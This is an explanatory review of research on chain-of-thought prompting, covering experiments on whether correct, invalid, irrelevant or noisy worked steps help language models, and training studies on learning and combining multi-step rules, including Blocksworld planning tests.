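| What the steps might supply | In off-by-one addition | Change that tests for it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct content | The second stage adds 1 | Make the steps wrong, but keep the layout and the final answer |
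| A format to imitate | Write two short sums before answering | Keep the layout, but fill it with steps about something else |
| A decomposition of the problem | Ordinary sum first, shift second | Shuffle the steps, or squeeze them into one equation |
| Room for extra computation | Several more tokens before the answer | Replace the steps with dots |

The changes overlap, unfortunately. Wrong steps usually spoil the decomposition too, and steps about something else also remove the correct content.

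Placing the steps after the answer in each example helps to separate the effect of reading steps from the effect of writing them. The prompt contains the same information, but the model has to answer before it writes any steps of its own. It should still do better than with answer-only examples if it learns from reading the steps, but not if it benefits only from writing its own.

### Dots, equations and late explanations

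Wei and colleagues tried three of these changes in their 2022 paper, mainly on LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion weights. On GSM8K, LaMDA scored 6.5% with answer-only examples and 14.3% with examples that included worked steps. It scored 6.4% when dots replaced the steps, so the extra length alone did not help.

The dots gave the model more positions at which to compute but nowhere to record a result, since a dot is the same whatever the model has worked out. Wei and colleagues also used only as many dots as the equation had characters, and written steps are usually longer, so the test was a slightly weak check of whether extra computation alone helps.

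*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) cites tests in which two other models of the period, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, performed the same with meaningless filler as when they answered directly, but cautions that larger models might behave differently. Some newer models do benefit from filler. Claude Opus 4.5 gets about 45% of fairly easy competition maths problems right when it must answer at once, and about 51% when the prompt gives it more room for computation by putting the numbers from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer. Written reasoning helps much more, raising its accuracy to about 91%.

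Giving only an equation before the answer didn't help on GSM8K either (5.4%), but on SVAMP, a set of easier word problems, it brought LaMDA to 35.1%, nearly level with the 36.7% it got from full steps. Wei and colleagues thought that GSM8K problems were too hard for the model to turn into an equation in one step. In one GSM8K problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA's equation was 4+20×0.25, which takes a quarter of the minutes instead of the points. The equation equals 9, which happens to be the right answer to the problem, but LaMDA gave its value as 6. With full steps, it worked out that 25% more than 4 is 5 and added the two scores to get 9. Writing the steps as sentences seems to have helped here, since each sentence dealt with one part of the story.

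LaMDA scored 6.1% when the steps came after the answer. The eight complete solutions in the prompt improved its score only when it wrote its own working before answering. The same happened on an artificial task of joining the last letters of two words, so that "Lady Gaga" gives "ya". LaMDA got 77.5% right when the examples had the steps before the answer, 5.8% when they had only answers, and 0% when they had the steps after the answer.

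Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, made the same before-and-after comparison on three sets of questions about short texts. They generated one set artificially from invented facts. For example, a text might state that Danielle is a student and that Mary hangs out with Danielle, and the question might be who hangs out with a student. On this set text-davinci-002 scored 72.0% with answer-only examples, 86.9% with explanations before the answers and 81.1% with explanations after them. With explanations after the answers, the model answered before it wrote its own explanation, so reading the explanations in the prompt must have helped, perhaps by showing which two facts to connect. On the other two sets, explanations after the answers made practically no difference to this model's scores. Ye and Durrett were wary of drawing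 conclusions from this model's results because OpenAI had not said how it differed from its predecessors.

Explanations helped the three older models that Ye and Durrett tested only a little, and sometimes lowered their accuracy sharply. When InstructGPT had to write an explanation before judging whether one sentence followed from another, its accuracy fell from 56.8% to 41.8%. Ye and Durrett suggest that steps help most on program-like tasks such as arithmetic. Judging two sentences often involves no intermediate results to write down, as a sum does, so writing steps may make that task harder.

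Models could also copy the form of an explanation without getting the facts right. On the invented-facts questions, only 73% of the explanations InstructGPT wrote before its answers were true to the text, even though it just had to repeat two sentences from it. In one passage, a manga series had 24 volumes, but the model wrote 64, the number for a different series. False explanations usually came with wrong answers, and Ye and Durrett used this to flag answers likely to be wrong.

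### Correct, invalid and irrelevant steps

The best-known test of whether the content has to be correct is by Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They started from the eight GSM8K examples of Wei and colleagues and rewrote the steps by hand. One example is about Leah, who has 32 chocolates, and her sister, who has 42. They eat 35, and the question is how many are left. Here are three versions of the solution, slightly shortened:

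| Correct | Invalid but relevant | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Leah has 32 and her sister 42, which makes 32+42=74. | Leah has 32 and her sister 42, so the sister has 42−32=10 more. | Patricia wants 31 inches of hair left after donating 19, so she needs 19+31=50. |
| They eat 35, leaving 74−35=39. | They eat 35, and 10+35=45, leaving 45−6=39. | She has 29 now, so it must grow 50−29=21 more. |
| Answer: 39 | Answer: 39 | Answer: 21 |

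The invalid version subtracts where it should add, then introduces an unexplained 6 to reach 39. It is still about Leah's chocolates, and each step follows on from the one before. Wang and colleagues also made a version with the correct numbers and phrases in a jumbled order. They tested all of these versions with four models on a sample of 800 GSM8K problems. One of the models, Flan-PaLM, is a version of PaLM with further training that included worked solutions to maths problems.

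| Steps in the eight examples | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (answer only) | 15.4% | 15.2% | 15.0% | 21.8% |
| Correct | 48.5% | 54.5% | 37.0% | 63.8% |
| Invalid but relevant | 39.5% | 51.5% | 31.8% | 64.4% |
| Jumbled | 23.1% | 31.0% | 24.1% | 64.2% |
| Irrelevant | 11.0% | 16.2% | 16.4% | 64.5% |

With text-davinci-002, invalid steps gave 81% of the accuracy of correct ones. As a share of the improvement over answer-only examples, they gave

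> (39.5 − 15.4) / (48.5 − 15.4) = 73%

which is still remarkable for eight pieces of nonsense. The model didn't imitate the nonsense, either. When it got a problem right, its own steps were nearly always sound.

Wang and colleagues concluded that the validity of the steps matters only a little. In their view, the model had learned to reason in training, and the examples showed it what the output should look like. But correct steps did contribute something in their data. The two prompts gave different results on 196 of the 800 problems. The prompt with correct steps did better on 134 of these and the one with invalid steps on 62, a split far too uneven to be chance.

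The irrelevant and jumbled steps hurt performance much more. Wang and colleagues read 20 of the model's solutions after irrelevant examples and found that 15 were off topic, often about stock subjects such as cats and dogs. After examples with jumbled wording, 14 out of 20 solutions were incoherent. The model seems to have copied how the steps related to the question and to each other, but not the faulty logic within them. These relationships are a fairly abstract kind of format, and they overlap with decomposition.

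The irrelevant condition is hard to interpret because its examples also had wrong final answers (21 chocolates instead of 39). When Wang and colleagues made only the wording irrelevant, using Leah's numbers in the text about Patricia's hair and keeping the correct answer of 39, text-davinci-002 scored 32.8%. Much of the fall to 11.0% in the irrelevant condition therefore depended on the numbers and answers as well as the change of subject.

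Replacing the specifics of worked examples with abstract placeholders or unusual values is a gentler change, and it had even less effect. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh tried this in *Text and Patterns* (2022), and accuracy usually held up. As Wang and colleagues point out, the questions in most of these tests changed to match, so the reasoning was still correct. The result shows that a model doesn't need particular numbers or names in its examples, as one would hope if it were learning a method, but it is little evidence about whether the method has to be right.

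Critics objected that all this evidence came from a few fairly easy tasks. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, therefore used BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which earlier models had not beaten the average human rater. They wrote three examples with illogical reasoning for each task, all ending in the right answer, and tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on code. On average, Codex did almost as well with the illogical examples as with logical ones, and better than with answer-only examples, although the ranking varied a good deal from task to task.

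While preparing the prompts, they also found mistakes in at least three of the supposedly correct ones from earlier research. One of these replaced −41 with −61 halfway through a calculation and then gave −61×−3 as 123. That is the correct answer to the original problem, but −61×−3 is 183.

The illogical prompts were partly correct, however. In the example that Schaeffer and colleagues print, the task is to evaluate a chain of "not"s applied to "True". The bad step drops a "not" on the grounds that English doesn't allow multiple negatives. But the solution begins by correctly stating that brackets come first and that "not" takes priority over "and" and "or", and it works from the inside outwards, as a correct solution would. A model could learn a sensible procedure from this example and ignore the remark about English.

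The amount of correct material left in a worked solution can matter a great deal, at least in training. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports fine-tuning a model on worked solutions with some of the digits corrupted. Average accuracy was 62% with 70% of the digits corrupted, 4.3 points below the result with correct solutions, but fell to 2.7% with all of them corrupted. *Shape of Thought* (2025) similarly argues that solutions with wrong final answers can still be useful in training because many of their individual steps are right. These fine-tuning results may not carry over to prompts, but they suggest that researchers who test "wrong steps" need to report how wrong the steps are.

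Correct final answers in the examples may also protect a model from bad steps. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) studied the working for the test question, not the examples. When correct working ended in a line with the wrong answer, models with 3 to 7 billion weights followed that line between 63% and 100% of the time, while a model with 32 billion weights did so about 1% of the time. If small models treat examples the same way, a correct last line could outweigh many nonsensical steps above it, but the paper did not test this.

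### When the model already has the skill

Results like these, in which wrong steps work nearly as well as right ones, don't show whether the model can learn from correct steps. Suppose it can already solve the problem but tends to answer without writing out its working. Any example that gets it to write out its working will then help, and correcting the steps in the example will add nothing, because the model can supply better ones itself.

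Flan-PaLM is the clearest case. It had already trained on worked solutions to this kind of problem, and its score stayed within about two points of 64% however Wang and colleagues altered the steps, even when they used unrelated steps about Patricia's hair. With answer-only examples, it scored only 21.8%. Evidently it needed only the cue to write steps, so this test could not have detected any ability to learn a method from the prompt.

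With invalid steps in its examples, text-davinci-002 scored 39.5%, close to the 40.7% that Kojima and colleagues got from it with no examples and the prompt "Let's think step by step." The two studies used different samples and slightly different procedures, but the invalid examples seem to have helped about as much as that one sentence.

The random-label experiments had the opposite problem, because they included tasks on which the models did badly anyway. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the success of worked examples did not establish that models are good at learning to reason from a few demonstrations, but that their own findings did not rule it out either. They thought researchers would need to test this on tasks where models have less prior knowledge.

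### Less familiar tasks

The original paper already contained a hint that the choice of steps matters more on awkward tasks. On GSM8K, three people wrote steps for the same eight examples in their own styles, and LaMDA scored between 14.3% and 17.6%. But when Wei and colleagues tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items, two of them could not write steps that worked, while a third wrote steps that let the model do it perfectly. A general cue to reason in writing can't explain that difference, because all three prompts presumably provided one.

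*Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (Zhou, Tao and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a systematic test. One of its tasks is addition in base 9, which has no digit 9 and carries at nine instead of ten. To add 86 and 57, first add 6+7=13, which is one nine and 4 left over, so the last digit is 4 and the 1 is carried. Then 8+5+1=14, which is one nine and 5 left over, so the answer is 154.

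Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 three worked examples with extra statements inserted between the steps, but kept every correct step and final answer. Some of the extra statements were true but irrelevant, such as a list of the world's oceans, and others looked relevant but were wrong. The table gives accuracy at the highest level of noise, which for the arithmetic tasks meant six extra statements among eight correct steps.

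| Task | Clean steps | Irrelevant statements added | Wrong statements added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-9 addition | 46.4% | 26.6% | 6.0% |
| Base-11 addition | 23.9% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Turning commands into action codes | 32.7% | 23.0% | 22.7% |
| Working out family relationships | 45.7% | 41.4% | 28.3% |

In base 9, wrong statements in the examples removed most of GPT-3.5's accuracy, even though the prompt still contained the full correct method. Two wrong statements per example were enough to halve its accuracy to 23.2%. On GSM8K, by contrast, text-davinci-002 kept 81% of its accuracy when the example solutions were almost entirely invalid. Presumably GPT-3.5 had less confidence in base-9 arithmetic and relied more on the examples.

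The other rows show that unfamiliarity can't be the only factor that determines how much the content matters. The commands task uses a small artificial language in which, for instance, "turn around right" means turning right four times. A model has to learn much of this language from the examples, so wrong statements should do more damage than irrelevant ones, but they did no more. Family relationships are familiar to any language model, yet wrong statements lowered the score on that task by 17 points.

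It is also unclear why the wrong statements hurt. GPT-3.5 may have failed to learn the base-9 method from contaminated examples, or it may have known the method but copied the pattern of inserting stray sums into its working. In both cases, bad content in the examples affects the model's own steps, but only the first is about learning a rule. A cleaner experiment would start with a rule that the model can't apply without examples, then compare valid steps with invalid ones that reach the same answers. For off-by-one addition, "1+1=2, then 2+1=3" could become "1−1=0, then 0+3=3". The second version is correct arithmetic and reaches the right answer, but it doesn't show where the 3 comes from.

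*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that noise in the examples mostly made little difference to newer models on standard maths problems, as one would expect if they already have the skill. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) tested something closer to the irrelevant condition of Wang and colleagues. Swapping explanations between questions in the same dataset had mixed effects, while using explanations from a different dataset consistently lowered accuracy. So relevance still affects at least some current models, although they got a fair number of answers right even with mismatched explanations.

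*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) tested a less familiar task, in which models had to learn the meaning of made-up symbols from the examples. A star before two words means replacing each with its opposite, and a hash after them means swapping their order, so "* Rich Humble #" becomes "Proud Poor". The prompt contained some examples of each operation alone and some of the two together. Adding more single-operation examples made models worse at the combined task, and writing out the middle stage ("Poor Proud #") in the combined examples did not fix this. The models usually copied the two-step layout, but in the first step they sometimes matched the wrong examples and carried out the wrong operation. The prompt correctly showed how to split the task and perform each operation, but the models still had to work out which examples applied to which step.

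## Learning a multi-step rule with and without visible steps

The experiments with damaged steps don't show how much correct steps help when the rule is new. A simple count suggests they should help a lot. Researchers have tested this mainly on small networks trained from scratch.

### Counting the candidate rules

Suppose that a rule applies L operations in a row and that each comes from a known set F. If F has 100 operations and L is 3, a learner that sees only questions and answers has to consider whole combinations:

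> |F|^L = 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000

If the examples also show the value after each operation, the learner can work on one operation at a time:

> |F| × L = 100 × 3 = 300

Take the rule "add 5, double, subtract 3". An answer-only example might be 4 → 15, which fits the correct rule but also fits "double, add 5, add 2" and many others. The worked example is 4 → 9 → 18 → 15, and its first arrow alone rules out every rule that begins by doubling. A second example would settle whether the step from 9 to 18 means doubling or adding 9. With six operations instead of three, there are a trillion combinations to consider, against 600 single operations. (These are upper limits for the answer-only case, since some combinations always give the same answers. Adding 5 and then 2 is the same as adding 2 and then 5.)

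Singling out one of the million possible rules takes about 20 bits of information, whether the learner identifies the whole rule at once or each of its three steps separately, because log₂(1,000,000) = 3 × log₂(100). A learner with unlimited computing power could try every combination, and might need only a handful of answer-only examples. Worked examples help a more limited learner because each one contains three results instead of one, and because they split a search through a million rules into three searches through 100 options each.

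This saving requires that the steps be correct and that each depend only on what the example shows, such as the question and the earlier values. If the examples leave out the value after the second operation, the learner has to search for the second and third operations together, and the count rises from 300 to 100 + 100² = 10,100. The learner must also be able to learn each operation separately. If one of them is as hard as the original problem, splitting the problem up helps very little.

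### Filtering the prompt for one step

A model also has to work out which parts of a worked example belong to which step. *Dissecting Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Papailiopoulos and colleagues, 2023) proposes that it does this by filtering. For the step it is working on, the model picks out the values just before and just after that step in every example and ignores the rest. This leaves a set of answer-only examples of a single operation. The model learns the operation from them, writes the result for the new problem, and does the same for the next step.

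Their test rule was itself a small neural network with two steps:

> s = max(0, Wx)
>
> y = v · s

The input x is a list of d numbers. The first step turns it into k intermediate numbers, each a weighted sum of the inputs with negative results set to zero. The second step adds these up using another set of weights. Every prompt had new weights, as in Garg and colleagues' experiments with linear functions.

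With d = 10 and k = 8, there are 80 unknown weights in W and 8 in v. An answer-only example gives one number, so a learner needs roughly 88 examples to find them all. A worked example also gives the 8 intermediate numbers, each of which depends on only 10 unknowns. The number of examples needed then grows with the larger of d and k, instead of with d times k.

Li and colleagues proved that a transformer can carry out this procedure if it contains a component that can solve linear regression. They proved only that suitable weights exist, so they also trained networks to see what happens in practice. They used three set-ups, which separate reading steps from writing them:

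- With answer-only examples, the networks never got the error down to zero, even with 12 layers and 100 examples.
- With worked examples but a direct answer, a 12-layer network solved the task and a 6-layer one did not.
- With worked examples and written steps, the 6-layer network solved it from about 60 examples, and it needed no more when k rose from 4 to 16.

Sixty examples is several times the number the theory requires, perhaps partly because when an intermediate value is zero, the network can tell only that the sum was not positive. But the pattern matches the theory. For example, doubling d doubled the number of examples needed. Reading the steps helped even when the network had to answer immediately, though it then needed more layers to do both operations in a single pass. These networks had been trained on this kind of prompt, unlike LaMDA, which gained nothing on GSM8K from steps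 placed after the answers.

A second task gave direct evidence of filtering. The rule multiplied the input by six matrices in sequence, each drawn from a fixed set of four, giving 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. Networks trained with every step visible only had to memorise the four matrices and could then infer the whole rule from one worked example. Networks trained on answers alone did no better than least squares, so they had evidently not memorised the combinations. Li and colleagues then replaced all the values in the examples with random numbers, except those just before and after the step being tested. This did not change the error of the networks trained on steps.

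Filtering is easier here than in ordinary text because the values for a given step always appear in the same positions. Language models can still filter incorrectly, as when they matched the wrong examples to a step in the task with made-up symbols.

Written steps can also help when the examples contain none. In *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, Huang, Wang and Lee (2025) studied a one-layer transformer, simplified to allow exact proofs. It had to state the coefficients of a linear function from plain input-output pairs. They proved that without written steps it can do no better than one step of gradient descent, a method that improves a guess in small steps, and that this leaves a large error. If the network writes down each guess and reads it back, it can take many steps and recover the coefficients almost exactly. They also proved that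 training can find this solution. Each written step is a guess at the whole rule, so the steps add computation without splitting the rule into parts. The limit applies to a single layer, and the deeper networks of Garg and colleagues solved linear functions without writing anything.

### A bound with one term per step

Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, tried to find out when a given way of splitting a task will help a pretrained model. Their main result for worked examples, published in March 2026, is an upper limit on the model's error. With slightly simplified notation, it is

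> error on a new prompt ≤ Σₖ O(exp(Sₖ²)) × Eₖ

The sum has one term for each step k. Eₖ is the model's worst error at that step on prompts like those in its training, so it is small when the model can already do the step well. Sₖ, which Tong and colleagues call a Lipschitz constant, measures how sharply the error can change along a path from the new prompt to a familiar one. Sₖ is large when the examples leave the task unclear, because a small change to the prompt can then switch the model to a different task.

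Their example prompt pairs Japan → Tokyo and France → Paris, followed by the USA. Tokyo and Paris are each both the capital and the largest city, so the answer could be Washington or New York. Australia → Sydney and Turkey → Istanbul are much less ambiguous because neither city is a capital. In a related test, models had to name a sport associated with a country. A Qwen model with 235 billion weights got 60% right when eight examples made it clear which kind of sport to name, compared with 20% when the examples were ambiguous.

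The limit for a prompt without steps has a single term, O(κ^(S²)) × E, where κ is a number above 1 that reflects how far the prompt is from the training prompts. Some invented numbers show how splitting a task might help. If κ is e (about 2.7) and we ignore the constants, a whole task with S equal to 2 has a multiplier of e⁴, or about 55. With three clear steps, each with S equal to 1, the multipliers add up to 3 × e, or about 8. But if each step is as unclear as the whole task, they add up to about 164, which is worse than not splitting the task.

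Tong and colleagues tested this with seven-digit addition on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model that they had first trained on six-digit addition. Accuracy rose substantially when the steps used only six-digit addition, one-digit addition and multiplication by 10, all of which the model could do. Steps that still required seven-digit addition led to lower accuracy than no steps, and accuracy fell further as they added examples.

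The result fits the theory, but the comparison wasn't entirely fair. The model had also trained on 500,000 problems written the first way and none written the second way, so unfamiliar formatting could explain part of the difference. The theory is also hard to use for prediction, because it compares upper limits on error, which may be far from the actual errors, and nobody knows how to measure Sₖ for a real model and prompt.

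### Training on prompts with and without steps

Kothapalli, Firooz and Sanjabi (2025), in *CoT-ICL Lab*, built a task closer to language, in which the rules and values consist of tokens. Each example starts with four input tokens. The rule repeatedly computes a new token from some of the existing ones, including earlier results, and the last token is the answer. Each prompt has its own rule, made up of a pattern of which tokens feed into which and a set of small random networks that compute the new tokens. The researchers trained transformers of 4, 8 and 12 layers, with up to 700 million weights, on 3.2 million such prompts. The examples included the intermediate tokens for some models and omitted them for others.

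On easy versions of the task, with a vocabulary of 64 or 128 tokens and 30 examples per prompt, networks trained with and without visible steps reached about the same final accuracy, but those that saw steps got there sooner. With 256 tokens, the 4-layer network's accuracy jumped after about 800,000 training prompts, but only if it saw steps. With 512 or more tokens, the 4-layer network failed even with steps, while the deeper networks succeeded. Raising the number of examples from 30 to 40 let the 4-layer network catch up, so extra examples can partly make up for a lack of depth.

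Even with the steps visible, accuracy fell at every size as the chain grew from three tokens to five, and within a chain it was lowest for the last tokens. Counting the candidate rules does not account for this. A learner that writes its own steps can make a mistake in any of them, and later steps then build on the mistake.

A follow-up, *To Think or Not to Think* (Kothapalli, Fatahibaarzi and colleagues, 2025), tested whether training only on worked examples has a drawback. It used meta-training, in which a network trains on many prompts that each have a different rule, so that it learns how to learn from examples. A 12-layer network trained only on worked examples reached an accuracy of about 0.93 when all 39 examples in a test prompt had steps. When none of them did and the researchers made the network write steps anyway, its accuracy fell to about 0.18.

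The remedy was to train on a mixture of examples with and without steps. The researchers varied the share of worked examples from one training prompt to the next. In the mixture that worked best for test prompts without steps, about a third of all examples had steps, and a network trained on it scored about 0.78 on those prompts. It had apparently learned to work out the missing steps itself. But a network trained only on answers, and answering directly, did about equally well. Including steps in the prompt raised the best score by about 15 points, a useful gain but a smaller one than the difference between 300 candidates and a million might suggest. Presumably 39 answers contain a good deal of information about the rule even without the steps.

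### Failure and success on new combinations

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) present the best-known evidence that networks don't learn each operation separately, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*. A network that did should be able to combine the operations in new ways. They trained networks from scratch on two operations. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet (APPLE becomes NCCYR), and the other moves the first letter to the end (APPLE becomes PPLEA). Each problem named two operations to apply in order, and the network wrote the intermediate string and then the answer.

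The networks got every problem right when the test used combinations from training. When they had trained on three of the four possible pairs and were tested on the fourth, they got 0.01% exactly right. When the test involved an operation missing from training, they got none right. Networks trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, typically by adding or dropping letters to make four. Zhao and colleagues concluded that apparent reasoning is a "brittle mirage" that depends on similarity to the training data.

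The result for the fourth pair looks less general given the pairs used in training. With the two operations labeled A and B, the networks trained on AA, AB and BA and were tested on BB. Whenever the first operation in a training problem was B, the second was A, so a network could solve those problems without reading the second instruction. The errors fit this explanation. On BB problems, the networks wrote the correct intermediate string 100% of the time but nearly always gave the wrong final answer. The same happened when the networks trained on the other three pairs and were tested on AA.

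The zero scores on missing operations are even less surprising, because a network that has never seen B could not have learned what B does. A person in the same position would fail too. After a little training on the new combinations, around 0.015% of the data, the networks learned them quickly.

Zhao and colleagues also give a theorem that the test loss can exceed the training loss by at most 2B times the distance between the training and test problems, plus a small sampling term. B is the largest possible loss, and the distance runs from 0 to 1. For an entirely new combination, the training and test problems don't overlap, so the distance is 1 and the bound is at least 2B. Since no loss can exceed B, the theorem is consistent with any result on new combinations, including perfect accuracy.

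Goedecke, who writes a blog on software and AI, raised two other objections. He argued that the task is computation rather than reasoning, because reasoning requires choosing between options and being able to change course, as when a reasoning model writes "Wait" and tries something else. This is a fair warning against applying the result to reasoning models, but it matters less for whether a network can learn and combine fixed operations, which is a question about computation. Goedecke also thought the model was too small. That objection seems weaker, since the networks ranged from 62,000 to 3 billion weights and two fine-tuned models with 8 and 14 billion showed similar trends.

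Two other studies found that training on steps did let models handle new combinations. In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts about 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Some training problems chained two facts, as a question about the capital of the country where someone was born would. The training data contained all the individual facts, but some pairs of relations never appeared together.

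When the network was trained on answers alone, it eventually learned to solve new problems with familiar pairs of relations, but it never learned to solve those with unfamiliar pairs, even after millions of training steps. When it was also trained to write the intermediate entity, it was nearly perfect on familiar pairs within about 4,000 training steps and later learned to solve problems with unfamiliar pairs too.

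Yao and colleagues traced the reason to how the network uses its layers. Without written steps, the network identified the intermediate entity around layer 5 of 8, which left only the last few layers to look up the second fact. Once it had written the entity down, it could start the second lookup from the first layer, as it would for any single fact. Errors in the second step of the training data had little effect when they made up less than about 20% of cases, but errors in both steps did more harm.

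Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, tested longer chains in November 2026. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, on strings of six symbols and five operations, such as reversing a string or duplicating symbols. The models trained on chains of three operations and then faced longer ones:

| Operations in the test chain | Trained with steps | Trained without steps |
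|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.3% | 75.9% |
| 5 | 95.7% | 30.2% |
| 7 | 88.9% | 11.0% |
| 9 | 79.3% | 5.1% |

They also left one operation out of all the longer training chains, so the model saw it only on its own. On nine-step chains, models trained with steps still scored between 67% and 87%, depending on which operation was left out. The networks of Zhao and colleagues failed in a similar case, but here the model had seen each operation separately and many different combinations of the others.

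The content of the written steps also mattered. At each step, the model copied out the current string and the list of operations still to do. When Liang and colleagues removed both, average accuracy on seven-step chains in the left-out-operation test fell from 85% to 68%. The model still had access to its earlier text, but keeping track of its position in the chain was harder. This is good evidence for the assumption that each step should depend only on visible information, preferably information that is easy to find.

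Liang and colleagues proved that the final error is at most the sum of the errors at each step, multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of tokens in a step but not with the number of steps. The proof relies on the fact that a wrong answer requires at least one wrong step. Each added step can still increase the sum. In their experiment, the model was 99.3% accurate on three steps, which implies an accuracy of about 99.8% per step. At that rate it would have been 98% accurate on nine steps, but it was only 79% accurate. The individual steps must therefore also have become less reliable in longer chains, perhaps because the strings and lists of operations looked less like those in training.

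These results suggest that training on steps lets a network combine operations in new ways if it has learned the operations separately, was trained on enough variety that it must use each instruction, and has access to the current state of the problem. Zhao and colleagues tested networks that were trained without that variety and, in some tests, without one of the operations at all. Pretraining may have helped Liang and colleagues' model, but it can't be necessary, because Yao and colleagues trained theirs from scratch.

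### From trained networks to prompts

In the letter, fact and symbol experiments, the model learned the operations during training and the question names the ones to apply, so success there doesn't show that a model can learn an operation from a prompt. The experiments with matrices and token chains are closer to prompting, because the rule appears only in the examples and the weights stay fixed during the test. But those networks had trained on huge numbers of similar prompts, while an ordinary language model would have to learn the same ability from general text.

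The training experiments show that worked examples can contain enough information to learn the rule, and that a transformer can use it. They also suggest what to check in a prompt, such as whether the model can already do each step and whether the steps show everything it needs. They can't show that a particular language model will learn from the prompt. A small network's failure also doesn't show that a language model would fail, since the language model may already be able to do the operation the small network was missing.

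*To Think or Not to Think* includes one direct comparison, using a version of the token task with random words. Each new word was made by cutting up two earlier words and shifting letters along the alphabet, a procedure the prompt never described. Eight models from the Qwen2.5 series, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, received up to 39 worked examples, and all of them scored zero, including two trained to imitate a reasoning model. After fine-tuning on 1,000 prompts of this kind, a 7-billion-weight model reached 67%, the 1.5-billion version 15%, and the 0.5-billion version 0.4%.

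The fine-tuning may have taught the models the procedure itself as well as how to read worked examples. Every prompt seems to have used the same method of cutting and shifting, so the models could have stored it in their weights and used the examples only to find out which words to combine. The models also had trouble carrying out the procedure. When the 7-billion-parameter model gave a wrong final word, it had both intermediate words right about 30% of the time. These eight models are small by current standards, and a larger one might do better from the prompt alone. But without further training, dozens of correct worked examples were not enough for these models to learn an unfamiliar procedure.

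## Carrying a demonstrated procedure to longer and different problems

The small Qwen models that scored zero on random words had to work out a procedure that the prompt never described. The task is easier when each example explains the whole method in plain words. A model can then solve a new problem of the same size by following the text closely and changing the details, so such a problem can't show whether the model has learned the method.

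Suppose a prompt shows how to add two-digit numbers in columns. Transfer could then take several forms:

- longer problems, such as adding two ten-digit numbers, which repeat the same steps more often
- new combinations of steps, such as 52+19−34 when the examples show addition and subtraction only separately
- variants that the same method solves, such as a column of three numbers instead of two.

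A person who understands column arithmetic can do all of these, but models often manage one and fail at another. For instance, the networks that Zhao and colleagues trained on four-letter strings failed on five-letter strings.

### Stacking blocks

*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) reports the best-known test of whether a model can apply a written procedure beyond its examples. The test uses Blocksworld, a standard problem in automated planning research. Lettered blocks stand on a table, some in towers, and the solver lists the moves that turn this arrangement into a required one. The solver can pick up a block from the table, put one down, stack one on another or unstack it. It can hold only one block at a time and can take a block only if nothing is on top of it. A program then checks the plan.

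One simple method solves every such problem. The solver moves every block onto the table, then builds the required towers from the bottom up. The plan is never more than twice as long as the shortest one.

In the main comparison, every block started on the table and the goal was a single tower. The solver only had to find the bottom block and add the others in the stated order. The towers had between 3 and 20 blocks, and there were 261 problems in all. Stechly and colleagues tried several kinds of worked example, which ran from general to narrow:

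1. The most general kind listed the arrangement before each move, the reason the rules allowed the move, and the arrangement after it. This format would suit any planning problem.
2. The next kind demonstrated the universal Blocksworld method of taking everything apart and rebuilding.
3. The narrowest kind in this comparison only built a tower from loose blocks. Its two examples had towers of two and three blocks.

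They also tested answer-only examples, and prompts with no examples at all.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, direct answering | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| No examples, "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Answer-only examples, mixed problems | 6.1% | 13.7% | 16.4% |
| Worked examples that justify each move | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Worked examples of the universal method | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
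| Answer-only examples, single towers | 8.8% | 18.0% | 15.7% |
| Worked examples, single towers | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

With the narrow worked examples, GPT-4's score rose from 3.8% to 59.3%. Stechly and colleagues wrote that only this prompt kept an improvement near that size, and concluded that models match patterns instead of learning general procedures from demonstrations.

Their own table doesn't support the first part of this very well. The universal method brought GPT-4 to 51.3%, which is 86% of the improvement it got from the narrow prompt. GPT-4-Turbo did almost as well with the universal method as with the narrow one, and Claude did better with it by more than 12 points. The universal examples all began with towers to take apart, while the test problems had none. The models therefore had to skip the first half of the method and go straight to the second, which is a modest case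 of transfer to a variant. (The universal examples also built slightly taller towers, of three and four blocks, and this may have helped a little.)

The evidence about length is stronger. Accuracy fell steeply with every prompt as the towers grew, although a conventional planning program solved every problem. A score of 59% is poor for a task in which the next move is always obvious, but it probably includes successes on towers more than slightly taller than those in the examples. If the 261 problems were spread evenly over the heights, a model that solved every tower up to some height and none above it would have to reach about 13 blocks to score 59%.

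On GSM8K, "Let's think step by step" produced most of the benefit of worked examples, and invalid steps did nearly as well as valid ones. In the Blocksworld results in the table, the same sentence added about one point for GPT-4, while answer-only examples of the right kind added five. Worked examples that justified each move added only three points, even though their steps were correct and very detailed. The steps explained why each move was legal but not how to choose it. GPT-4's training data surely included text about Blocksworld, so the successful examples may have elicited a strategy it had already learned. But eliciting it required the content of the steps, not just a general cue to reason.

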